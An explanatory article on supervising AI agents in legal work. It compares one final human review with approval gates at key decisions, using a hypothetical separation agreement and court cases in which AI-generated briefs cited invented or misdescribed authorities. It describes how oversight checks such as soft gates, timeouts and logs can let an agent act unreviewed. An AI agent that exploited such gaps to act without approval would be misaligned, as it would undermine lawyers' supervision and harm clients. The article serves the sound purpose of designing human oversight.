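# Approval gates and final review in agentic legal workflows

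## Legal work done by AI agents, and two ways to review it

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where the software stops until an authorised person approves, edits or rejects a stated decision. In legal practice that person is a lawyer, and the software may now be an AI agent that handles a matter in linked steps, such as collecting the facts, working out which law applies, looking up the statutes, drafting a document and sending it out for signature. Law firms and in-house legal departments can supervise such an agent in two main ways. Under final review, a lawyer checks the output once, after the agent has done all its preparatory work. With approval gates, a lawyer reviews the agent's decisions at chosen steps, for instance settling which law governs before the agent looks up any statutes. The lawyer has a professional duty to supervise the work under either design.

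### From one answer to a chain of steps

A chatbot answers questions with text. A lawyer who asks one whether Texas courts enforce non-compete clauses (promises not to work for a competitor after leaving a job) gets a few paragraphs that she can read and check. Nothing further happens until she acts on them.

An AI agent is a language model with access to other software, which lets it pursue a goal over many steps without a fresh instruction for each. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), attributes the difference between agents and standalone models largely to planning, memory and tool use. Planning breaks a large task such as due diligence into subgoals. Memory keeps the context of a case from one stage to the next, and tool use lets the model query a statute database instead of relying on what it learned in training. More importantly for supervision, the State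 Bar of California's professional responsibility committee notes in the bar's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an agentic system may also complete a task without any human review or approval.

An agentic legal workflow is a sequence of legal tasks in which an AI system plans or carries out several steps, each using the results of earlier ones. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on building human approval into AI workflows, describes the general structure as a graph without loops, in which steps that retrieve context and make decisions lead to verification and then to an action outside the system. An early error can affect every later step. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, warn that later agents may treat an earlier error as fact and take an irreversible action based on it before any human has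 looked at the full chain.

That closing action is also new. Butler (2026), in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*, quotes Ankita Upadhyay of Thomson Reuters: "generative AI gives you an answer. Agentic AI takes an action". Walker, in *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, gives the example of a badly drafted clause. If a model only drafts the clause, a lawyer reads it before the client does, but if an agent also updates the contract and emails the result to the client, the client may well be the first human to read it. Meyers and Adler (2026), the chairman and the AI governance director of the US law firm Akerman, conclude in *Who supervises the system?* that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions".

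### Which legal tasks agents now perform

Agents are already used in most parts of legal practice, though many accounts of their use come from the companies that sell them. Liu and colleagues sort existing systems into five areas: legal research, litigation, compliance, advisory and transactional work, and administration. The State Bar of California gives more everyday examples, such as revising a pleading over several rounds, preparing discovery responses (the documents and answers one side must give the other before trial), coordinating document review and handling client intake.

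At the patent firm Landfall IP, according to TechTarget's *AI in law offices*, an agent joins calls with inventors, asks questions and extracts the relevant information in about 25 minutes, then researches whether a patent is available, with a human in the loop. The start-up Mixus sells agents that attorneys instruct by email and that send back redlines (marked-up contracts), issues lists and tables of share ownership. Its platform, presented in Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), includes firm-level approval workflows. Thomson Reuters' *Agentic workflows for legal professionals* describes a company-formation workflow that draws up a plan, retrieves templates, identifies the jurisdiction's requirements, asks for missing details and delivers a draft ready for filing. In Palm Beach County, Florida, the courts use an agent to identify, classify and route incoming filings,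 and Butler reports that the county has processed up to 5 million documents this way.

Tests of legal AI have changed along with the work. Most older tests pose single questions, as *Legal Research Bench* (2026) observes, whereas a research agent has to find authority, validate it and synthesise it into an answer. In May 2026 the legal AI company Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reported more than 1,200 tasks from 24 practice areas, and Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives a later count of 1,749. Practising lawyers broke real client matters into the tasks a partner would hand to an associate. Each task supplies an instruction and the client's documents and asks for a work product such as a memo, a redline or a filing. The agent passes only if it meets every criterion in the marking scheme.

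LAB is good evidence of what agent builders want agents to do, but poor evidence of how much firms rely on them. *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You*, a Harvey press release from the same month, reports that legal teams have created more than 25,000 custom agents on the company's platform, but this is a vendor's count of agents and doesn't measure how many matters they handled.

Bar associations have started to address AI agents specifically. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on agentic AI and "systems authorized to act". *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported in December that the Florida Bar had drafted an advisory opinion, which was still awaiting a vote. The draft gives the example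 of an AI system that manages a lawyer's calendar. The system could assign agents to go through her email, record and transcribe meetings, notify attendees and develop agendas, and each of those tasks has its own risks. The draft would keep agents out of depositions and the negotiation of claims altogether.

### A separation agreement for a remote employee

Suppose a Texas company wants to part with an employee and asks its law firm for a separation agreement, the contract that sets the terms of his departure, with a non-compete clause. The employee lives in California and works remotely, and his employment contract specifies Texas law. The firm gives the job to an AI agent, which works through six steps.

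1. **Gather the facts.** The agent reads the employment contract and the personnel file and extracts the parties, the employee's place of work and the law that the contract names.
2. **Determine the jurisdiction.** From those facts it proposes which state's law governs the agreement, and the non-compete in particular.
3. **Retrieve the statutes.** It searches a legal database for the relevant provisions of that state.
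4. **Analyse them.** It applies the provisions to the facts and concludes which clauses the company can use.
5. **Draft the agreement.**
6. **Route it for signature.** It sends the document to the employee and to an officer of the company through an electronic signature service.

The first five steps change nothing outside the firm and its client. The sixth gives the employee a document, which is an irreversible action because the workflow cannot undo it by itself. Step 2 is reversible but still matters a great deal, because California law voids nearly all non-compete clauses in employment, while Texas law enforces reasonable ones. Step 2 is therefore a decision point, a step whose result determines what later steps will do, in this case steps 3, 4 and 5.

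Suppose the agent makes a plausible mistake at step 2. It finds the clause in the employment contract that names Texas law, assumes that clause settles the question, and records Texas as the governing law.

### The same matter under each design

With only a final review, the agent runs from step 1 to step 5 without stopping, and the lawyer sees nothing until the agreement is complete. It contains a severance payment, a non-compete clause and a sentence choosing Texas law. If the agent has attached its research, the research cites Texas statutes, which may well be genuine and support the clause under Texas law. The employee's California address is in the file and perhaps in the opening lines of the agreement. But nobody has asked the lawyer which state's law applies, so she has to think of that question herself while reviewing everything else.

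She can still change anything at this stage because nothing has gone out. But if she only replaced "Texas" with "California", the research, analysis and non-compete clause would still rest on Texas law, so the agent has to repeat the work from step 2 (or she has to redo it by hand). If she misses the error and approves the agreement, the agent sends it, and the employee receives a clause that may be void where he lives.

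The second design puts one gate after the jurisdiction step and another before routing. The workflow now halts after step 2 and shows the lawyer only the proposal that Texas law governs, the employee's address, the wording of the clause in his contract, and the agent's reason for preferring the contract to the address. The statute search has not begun, so the mistake takes only one edit to fix. She can change the answer to California and let the workflow continue, or reject the proposal and ask for further facts, such as whether the employee has always worked from California.

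The agent then retrieves and analyses California provisions and produces a draft that either omits the non-compete or includes a warning about it. At the second gate, the lawyer sees the draft, the authorities behind it and the list of recipients. She can still change the wording, clauses and recipients. She can also change the jurisdiction, but doing so this late takes as much work as it would have under final review. After she approves the draft and it is sent, the company can withdraw the agreement or send a corrected version, but the employee may already have read the first one. Once both sides have signed, any change needs his consent.

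The gated version interrupts her twice instead of once, and it helps only if she answers the first question correctly. If she glances at the Texas clause and clicks "approve," she confirms the error the gate was meant to catch.

### Four things that resemble a gate

*Agent-Native Applications*, a 2026 paper on software built around agents, divides human review into four steps: the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The pause makes the review a gate, so if the lawyer does nothing, the workflow waits, for a week if need be.

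A notification fails that test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, sorts an agent's actions into those it may take without asking, those it takes while notifying the user, and those that need explicit approval first. The handbook calls the middle tier a "soft gate", but the agent proceeds regardless and the user can only undo the action afterwards. It puts sending an email in this tier because it treats the action as recoverable. That may suit an internal message, but not an email that delivers a separation agreement to the other side. An approval request with a time limit can also amount to a notification followed by a delay, because one of the handbook's options for an unanswered request is to let the agent proceed with a safe default.

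An audit comes even later, after the agent's work has been used. An auditor might read the log, find that the agent applied Texas law to a Californian employee, and correct the instructions for next time. That is worth doing, but it doesn't fix the agreement already signed. A full log also doesn't ensure that anyone understands it. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* warns against mistaking the volume of logging for oversight.

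Automated checks run beforehand and can stop a workflow, but no lawyer makes the decision. Liu and colleagues describe research systems that, before answering, check whether an authority is valid for the jurisdiction and date. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) shows how such checks and gates fit together. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk actions, and a human decides the rest. Only the human decision is an approval gate. In the separation agreement, an automated check could compare the employee's home state with the state named in his contract and halt the workflow if they differ. If the workflow then waits for a lawyer to choose between the two states, the firm also has a gate.

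The last of the four is a lawyer's freedom to interrupt. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that Sagar Shah of McKinsey, speaking at a London conference, distinguished a human "in command", without whose sign-off the agent takes no binding action, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and steps in when needed. A human on the loop has to notice a problem before stepping in. Artzt and deVadoss argue that the responsible person needs the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm, not just a theoretical ability to intervene. A lawyer who can stop the agent but is in a meeting while it runs from step 1 to step 6 has the authority but lacks the information and the time.

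### When the last check is also a gate

The same check can be both a final review and a gate, because "final review" refers to when the check happens and "gate" to whether it can stop the work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, separates approval before an action from review after it, in which a person inspects the result before the work goes further. The lawyer who approves the draft separation agreement does both, since she reviews the drafting after it is done and authorises the sending before it happens. Her final review is a gate if the agent cannot route the document without her approval, but not if the signature service will send it at five o'clock whatever she does.

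Final review is a single check at the end of the work, while approval gates add checks before steps that depend on an earlier decision and before steps that cannot be undone.

The general counsel in Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) acknowledged that approving every action becomes less practical as agents chain more tasks together. They regarded a staged workflow, with defined checkpoints and a limited scope at each step, as the more durable control. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) goes further and treats reviewing output after the fact as a reactive habit, which lawyers should replace by setting the agent's limits before it starts. Such limits could stop the agent from emailing the employee, but they would not tell it whether Texas or California law governs his non-compete, because that depends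 on facts the agent collects only after it starts work.

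## What a single final review catches and misses

Under final review, the mistakes that the lawyer finds in the separation agreement depend partly on what the agent hands her after step 5.

### What the lawyer receives

At a minimum, the reviewer gets the agreement, a few pages that name the parties and set out the severance payment, release of claims, non-compete and governing law. The agent may attach a research memo with the authorities behind each clause. It may also supply a log of the facts it extracted, the searches it ran and the reasons it recorded.

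The final reviewer can check a good deal from the agreement alone. If clause 3 promises twelve weeks of severance and the payment schedule adds up to ten, one of them is wrong, and she can see that without a log. With the memo and a legal database, she can also look up each authority, compare the quotations, and check whether the source supports the clause.

Other questions are about the agent's earlier work, and a reviewer can't answer them from the memo alone. A memo full of Texas authorities looks the same whether the agent searched California law and rejected it or never searched it. It also looks the same whether the agent took the employee's place of work from the personnel file or assumed it from the company's address.

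### Errors sorted by how visible they are

| Error | Example in the separation agreement | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | The memo cites a Texas decision that no court issued | A database search |
| Real authority that doesn't support the point | The memo cites a real trade secrets case on how long a non-compete may last | Reading the case |
| Wrong state's law, correctly cited | The memo quotes the Texas statute accurately for an employee in California | Asking which law applies, with his address at hand |
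| Source never retrieved | The memo omits a federal statute that limits the release | Knowing that the statute exists, or reading the search log |
| Fact wrongly assumed | The agreement states that the company has paid his bonus, and it hasn't | The payroll record |

An invented authority is the easiest error to find because a search for it returns nothing. Invented authorities are still a common problem, even in specialised products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports, citing a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, that legal research systems which retrieve documents before answering hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

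A real case cited for the wrong point takes longer to catch because somebody has to open the case and read it. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), Lori Will, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, wrote to the parties that some of the authorities in a discovery motion did not support the points they were cited for.

Missing sources are harder to catch, since there is no text to check. Suppose the employee is 52. Federal law then gives him at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age discrimination claims, and seven more to revoke it. A draft that gives him five days to sign doesn't misstate that law, because it never mentions it. A final review is enough if the lawyer handles separation agreements every week, because she will notice the short deadline at once. A lawyer who handles them less often will find nothing in the draft or the memo that points to the problem.

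Legal research cannot uncover the unpaid bonus. The sentence about it may be well drafted and consistent with the rest of the agreement, but only the company's records can show that it is false.

### Why a complete citation check passes the wrong law

Suppose the lawyer checks every citation in the Texas memo. The main one is section 15.50 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, which sets the conditions for an enforceable non-compete. The section is in force, the agent has quoted it accurately, and it supports a clause with reasonable limits on time, area and activity. Every citation passes her check, but the clause may still be void under the law where the employee lives.

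A citation check compares each authority in the memo with its source. It doesn't cover the choice of Texas law, because the draft's sentence "Texas law governs this agreement" cites no authority.

One state's new court rule shows the gap. As UNC Law Library quotes it, filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Texas memo would meet that standard if it were a court filing.

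The lawyer could also check whether each authority governs this employee. She would answer the same question at a jurisdiction gate, but in a final review nothing prompts her to connect an address on page one with a statute in the memo.

### How an early mistake spreads

The agent may record its answer at step 2 as a single line stating that Texas law governs. In step 3, it uses that line to narrow its search, so it never sees the California provisions. In step 4, it applies the Texas provisions to the facts and correctly concludes that Texas law allows the company to use a reasonable non-compete. In step 5, it drafts the clause. The agreement can be wrong even if the agent makes no mistakes in these last three steps.

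The mistake is also harder to see because the research, the analysis and the draft now agree with one another. A reader may take that agreement for confirmation, although all three rest on the same line. If the agent had made the mistake at step 5, the draft would conflict with the memo. Because the mistake came at step 2, the memo reflects it too, and the California address is almost the only thing that conflicts with it.

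Each added step is another chance for a mistake. As an illustration, if each of the five preparatory steps were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 77 percent of runs (0.95 to the fifth power) would contain no mistake. Real steps aren't independent, however, and the calculation ignores how much damage each mistake does. A wrong answer at step 2 spoils three later steps, while a wrong figure at step 5 may spoil only one clause.

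Errors can also spread from one matter to another. Walker points out that one superseded clause in a firm's bank of precedents can carry an error into dozens of matters if an agent relies on it. A lawyer who reviews the finished agreements one at a time sees a plausible clause in each. Butler warns that such failures can happen silently, sometimes repeatedly, before anyone detects them.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines the same pattern outside law, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Language models then tried to identify both from the logs. The best results were 53.5 percent accuracy for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step.

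Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025), annotated failed runs in a simulated household, an online shop and a set of general research questions. They describe cascading failures, in which one root error distorts the decisions after it. Feedback on the root error raised the agent's task success by up to 26 percent in relative terms. This supports correcting an error at its source, but it doesn't show that a lawyer at a gate would find the source, because in these experiments software diagnosed the error after the run had failed.

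### What a rejection costs

Repeating the work from step 2 may take the agent only a few minutes, so saving its time is a poor argument for gates.

The larger loss is the lawyer's own time. The new draft relies on different statutes and may no longer include a non-compete, in which case the company may want to pay less severance. She has to review the whole agreement again, not just the changes, perhaps on the afternoon when the client wants to send it. Under that pressure, she may be tempted to fix only the sentence she happened to notice.

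### Three filings that contained AI errors

Court records show lawyers making that kind of repair and suggest what earlier checks might have changed. In each case, however, people rather than an autonomous agent carried the work from one stage to the next.

Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute. On 9 April 2025 an Ellis George partner emailed an outline to the team that would write a brief, which included K&L Gates lawyers. He didn't tell them he had prepared it partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The team turned the outline into a ten-page brief and filed it on 14 April. According to the sanctions order on the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong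 in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as the court-appointed special master for part of the case, looked up several decisions on Westlaw and could not verify two of the citations. He emailed the lawyers at about four that afternoon. Two hours later they filed a new version that dropped the two citations he had named but kept about half a dozen other AI errors.

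The lawyers had also replaced an invented California case with a real Arizona Supreme Court decision, without changing the sentence it supported, which was about how sceptical California courts are of certain privilege claims. Wilner noted that the Arizona court may have relied partly on California law, so the citation was not necessarily useless. A check that the new case exists would succeed, but a reader would still have to ask why an Arizona decision was cited for the views of California courts. Wilner struck the briefs, refused the discovery the plaintiff wanted and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

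A gate at the handover on 9 April could have held the outline until someone verified its authorities. That check would have caught the fakes five days earlier, and it might have revealed the use of AI, which the K&L Gates lawyers neither knew about nor asked about. It would not have covered the whole brief, because the drafting team added most of the case authority later, according to the partner's declaration. A competent final check would have been enough. Wilner ordered a full review on 15 April, and by 18 April the partner had checked every citation and listed the errors.

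In the second case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger used a generative AI tool to revise a brief, which he filed on 22 January 2026. Five days later, opposing counsel reported that it contained fabricated quotations and false legal propositions. The partner filed a corrected brief the next day, but Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote that he had deleted quotation marks and kept the false statements of law.

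The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for one of those statements, that Delaware courts see fiduciaries' financial stakes as almost always aligned with those of the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. A check that the case exists would have passed the citation both before and after the correction.

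Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and that more than 200 employees had completed the firm's training. The partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

In November Will fined a Richards Layton attorney $2,500 for a lack of care, as Krebs (2026) summarises it in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) emphasises that the firm itself was not sanctioned.

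An earlier approval gate might have done little to prevent these errors. According to Brinsa, the tool helped draft and condense the arguments. If the false propositions entered at that stage, a lawyer who approved the list of authorities before drafting would have approved real cases, which the software would then have misdescribed. The brief needed a final reviewer who read *Perconti* itself.

The third filing was an emergency motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm, submitted to a bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. The motion contained AI hallucinations, a problem raised by opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner. Nine days after filing, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in a letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026) and attached a schedule correcting 21 of the motion's paragraphs.

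The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. In its letter, the firm admits that the team did not follow the AI policy. It adds that its ordinary citation review then missed the AI errors, along with others that seem to have come at least partly from people. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports the same admission. The letter is the firm's own account and doesn't explain how the citation review went wrong.

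Under the policy, lawyers were supposed to verify before filing, but by this account they could still file if they hadn't. An approval gate could have held the motion until someone recorded that they had done the check. That person might still have checked poorly, since one review had already failed. A better final check is the sounder remedy for errors of this type. An additional gate before drafting would help only if its reviewers worked more carefully than the final reviewers.

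More rounds of software review do not replace a lawyer's own check of the citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a defence lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He filed more false citations despite the court's warnings, and the judge then entered a default judgment against his client.

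In *Lacey*, *Leiske* and the Sullivan & Cromwell matter, the court or the opposing side found the errors. According to the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court in *Nuvola v. Wright* objected to being "the last line of defense" against fictional cases and found it troubling that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations.

These cases are rather weak evidence for approval gates, because the lawyers either skipped the final check or did it badly, and a careful check would have caught the errors. The cases do show that hurried repairs tend to fix only the words someone has complained about. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes another example from Oregon, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers there deleted fake cases but left the statements of law in place, and the court called it a coverup.

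### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court and tribunal decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October, according to Vaquill, it had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Some of the increase may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill counts 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 more by early October 2026.

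These figures can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound or how many faulty ones went unchallenged. Not every entry records a punishment, since Charlotin includes warnings and orders to explain. The list is also little help in choosing a type of review. For 466 of the 587 entries that involve lawyers, the AI tool is "implied" or "unidentified", and knowing the tool wouldn't show which step produced the mistake.

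The list also overrepresents errors that are easy to see. A judge who can't find a case knows that something is wrong. The Texas non-compete would probably never appear on the list, because the statute is real and the agreement goes to an employee, who may obey the clause. It would reach a court only if the two sides disputed it, and even then the judge might attribute the mistake to ordinary bad lawyering. So the list is good evidence that invented citations escape review, but it can't show whether they are more common than correct citations to the wrong law.

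### The case for one review at the end

The first advantage of final review is that the lawyer sees the whole agreement, whose parts depend on one another. For example, the company may have set the severance payment partly to compensate for the non-compete. A lawyer who approves the payment at one gate and strikes the non-compete at another has made two reasonable decisions that don't fit together, and she can see the conflict only when she reads both terms together.

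The schedule attached to the Sullivan & Cromwell letter also lists many ordinary mistakes. For example, a liquidator's declaration cited the wrong paragraphs of another witness's declaration. The firm believes the mistakes in these accompanying papers were clerical and not caused by AI. No gate before drafting could have caught them, because the papers had not been written yet.

A final review can also catch mistakes that enter late. The agent may have the right law and facts at step 4, then drop the word "not" at step 5. No gate before drafting can catch that error, so someone still has to read the draft.

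A single final review also takes less of the lawyer's attention. For a firm that prepares 200 separation agreements a month, adding one gate to every matter means 200 more interruptions a month. Most would concern employees who live and work in the state their contract names. Each interruption is also another occasion for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough.

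On responsibility, National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) argues that AI should draft, a lawyer should approve, and the system should record who approved what and when. This would let a client or court identify one person who vouched for the finished work. With agents, however, Butler reports a worry that it becomes hard to tell where human judgment ended after a chain of autonomous decisions.

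The person responsible for a filing may not have had time to read it. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports on a Delaware federal case in which the local lawyer said he had received a brief with false authorities at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that he and two colleagues had broken the rules of professional conduct, but fined only the colleagues.

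Gates can dilute responsibility when different people approve the work at each stage. If a junior lawyer has approved the choice of Texas at the first gate, the partner who reviews the final draft may treat that choice as settled. Having the same lawyer approve the work at every gate and the final draft avoids this risk.

### Reopening earlier steps from the full record

A defender of final review can answer the Texas example by proposing that the lawyer receive the full record along with the draft. If she doubts step 2, she can reopen it and correct the jurisdiction, just as she could have at a gate.

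The final reviewer can use a record of everything the agent did to reopen a step, but only a step she suspects, and the record may be far longer than the agreement. A firm still has good reason to keep one because, as Walker notes, courts increasingly expect parties to show where their documents and analysis came from.

The 14.2 percent result suggests how hard it can be to find the decisive step in a log. It shouldn't be generalized too far, because Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested language models on general tasks, and an employment lawyer would surely do better with a question about governing law. But she would do better because she knows to check the address, and knowing that, she hardly needs the log.

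The record is also weakest on omissions, because a search that the agent never ran leaves no entry. At step 2, the lawyer finds a tidy reason, that the employment contract names Texas law, with an accurate reference to the clause that names it.

A final review could catch more if the agent put a page at the front of the draft listing each decision and the facts for and against it. The first line might read: "Governing law: Texas, from the contract. Employee lives and works in California." The lawyer would then review the choice of law at the end of the process instead of at a separate jurisdiction gate. This could catch much of what the gate would catch, with one interruption instead of two.

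The remaining difference between the two designs is mostly timing, because a correction at the end still requires a second full reading. That reading is a small burden for a two-page confidentiality agreement, and a page listing the decisions made in the draft may be all the firm needs. The burden is much greater for a long agreement due out the same day, and the lawyers in *Lacey* and *Leiske* made only partial corrections even after someone had told them that their filings were wrong.

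## Choosing which decisions need an approval gate

If the firm put a gate after each of the five preparatory steps in the separation agreement, 200 agreements a month would produce 1,000 approval requests. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight people supervised AI agents on everyday tasks. One participant said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step, and seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. To address both complaints, the firm has to choose a few decisions for gates and leave the rest to the final review.

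### Five criteria

The case for a gate is stronger when many later steps depend on the decision. The choice of governing law, for example, determines the search, the analysis and the non-compete clause, so it has a stronger claim to a gate than the draft's file name, which affects none of them. *Sherlock* (2025), a paper on running agent workflows reliably, measures dependence by introducing faults at one step and observing how much the final output changes. Its software puts automated checks at the steps that are both error-prone and influential. A firm could make a rough measurement by hand by taking twenty closed matters, changing the agent's answer at one step, rerunning the later steps and counting the clauses that change.

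A decision should also have a gate if the next action can't be undone. For example, no later step in the workflow depends on the list of recipients, but one wrong address can send the agreement to a stranger, and finding the mistake later doesn't reverse the disclosure.

The firm also needs to know how often the agent errs at that step, preferably from corrections to its work on the firm's own matters rather than from a vendor's benchmark. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets five steps right 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent of the time. Once the user has verified step 1, their scheduling software schedules checks after steps 2 and 3, then lets the agent run to step 5. They also suggest updating the estimates as users confirm or correct the work, so that checks become rarer where the agent proves reliable.

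An approval gate is of little use unless the lawyer can judge the decision from a short evidence bundle, meaning the facts, sources and reasons the software shows her at the gate. She can judge a choice of governing law from half a page, but she can't tell from a list of retrieved statutes which ones are missing.

Some decisions belong to a lawyer or a client no matter how accurate the agent is. For example, professional rules leave it to the client to decide whether to settle a claim.

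Of the five criteria, an irreversible next action or a decision that belongs to a person is usually enough to justify a gate. The other three need to be weighed together, because an influential step doesn't need a gate if the agent almost never gets it wrong, and a gate won't help much with even a frequent error if the final reviewer will see it at once.

### The criteria applied to eight decisions

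In the table, a conflict check means checking whether the firm already acts for someone whose interests oppose the new client's. A privilege call means deciding whether a document, such as an email sent to a lawyer for advice, is confidential enough to withhold from the other side in litigation.

| Decision | What depends on it | Irreversible next action? | Where the agent is likely to err | Short bundle enough? | Whose decision? | Suggested gate |
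|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict check | The whole engagement | Partly, since the firm can't unlearn a client's secrets | Affiliated companies, changed names | Yes, for the matches found | Lawyer's, sometimes with client consent | Fixed, before the agent opens the file |
| Jurisdiction | Research, analysis, draft | No | Remote workers, contracts that name another state | Yes | Lawyer's | Fixed, or triggered by conflicting facts |
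| Research plan | Sources, analysis | No | Unfamiliar types of matter | Partly, since a missing question doesn't show | Lawyer can delegate it | Triggered by unusual matters |
| Source set | Analysis, draft | No | Omitted or outdated provisions | Poorly | Lawyer can delegate it | Usually none |
| Privilege calls | What the other side receives | Yes, once documents go out | Long email chains, in-house lawyers who also give business advice | Yes for one document, no for thousands | Lawyer's, on the client's behalf | Triggered for single documents, fixed before release |
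| Draft | Filing or signature | Only if the agent sends it automatically | Dropped words, wrong figures | No, she has to read it all | Lawyer's | Final review that also works as a gate |
| Filing | The court's and opponent's next moves | Yes | Wrong attachment, court or date | Yes | Lawyer's | Fixed |
| Signature | The parties' rights | Yes | Wrong version or recipient | Yes | Client's | Fixed |

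A firm should replace the column on likely mistakes with its own figures, which may change some answers in the last column.

The source set is the hardest case because much depends on it and agents do miss sources, but a lawyer who sees eleven genuine Texas provisions has no particular reason to ask about a twelfth. An automated check for outdated provisions and a final reviewer who knows the field may catch more than an approval gate. The research plan is a little easier to review because it is shorter, and a firm can put it on the same screen as the jurisdiction. The lawyer then approves "California law; search for limits on non-competes and waiver periods" with one click, and might notice that the plan leaves out final pay.

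For the separation agreement, the table leads back to a gate after the jurisdiction step and another before the document goes out.

### Counting the errors that escape

Suppose the agent makes a mistake at a given step in a share p of matters. If the step has a gate, the lawyer there catches a share g of those mistakes, and the final reviewer catches a share f of the ones that remain. A mistake escapes only if the agent makes it, the gate misses it and the final review misses it too. The expected number of escaped errors per matter is therefore

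**E = Σ p(1 − g)(1 − f)**

where the sum runs over all the steps and g is zero at any step without a gate.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The agent gets the jurisdiction wrong in 6 percent of matters, the retrieval in 8 percent and the draft in 10 percent. The final reviewer catches 40 percent of the jurisdiction errors, 50 percent of the retrieval errors and 80 percent of the drafting errors, because she can see the draft's wording but not the choice of law behind it. An approval gate after the jurisdiction step would catch 85 percent of the errors made there.

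| Escaped errors per 100 matters | Final review alone | Jurisdiction gate added | Gate, with a laxer final review | Gate, with every gate miss repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Retrieval | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **9.6** | **6.5** | **8.9** | **6.9** |

With final review alone, 9.6 errors escape per 100 matters, and a gate on the choice of jurisdiction cuts this to 6.5. A single gate prevents p × g × (1 − f) escapes, where p is the number of errors the agent makes at that decision per 100 matters, g is the share the gate catches, and f is the share final review would catch. For jurisdiction, that is 6 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about 3.1. A gate on the draft with the same catch rate would prevent only 1.7 escapes, although the agent errs most often there, because final review already catches most drafting errors.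 A gate on the source set would prevent 3.4, more than the jurisdiction gate, if the lawyer caught 85 percent of the mistakes. If she caught half, which seems more realistic for missing sources, it would prevent 2.

The final reviewer may read less carefully once she knows a lawyer has already approved the file. In the fourth column, her catch rates fall to 30, 40 and 65 percent, and the total rises back to 8.9. The gate still stops most jurisdiction errors, but she misses 2.3 more mistakes in retrieval and drafting, which have no gate.

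The formula also depends on the two reviews failing independently, which is doubtful. A lawyer who overlooked the California address at the gate may well overlook it again a day later. In the last column, the final reviewer repeats every miss made at the gate, so her catch rate for those errors is zero and 6.9 errors escape in total. That is only slightly worse than 6.5, because the gate leaves so few jurisdiction errors to miss twice. If a firm gives both reviews to the same lawyer to keep responsibility in one place, repeated misses would therefore add few errors on these figures. The greater risk is that she relaxes when reviewing the rest of the agreement. If she both relaxed and repeated her misses, 9.2 errors would escape and the gate would have achieved almost nothing.

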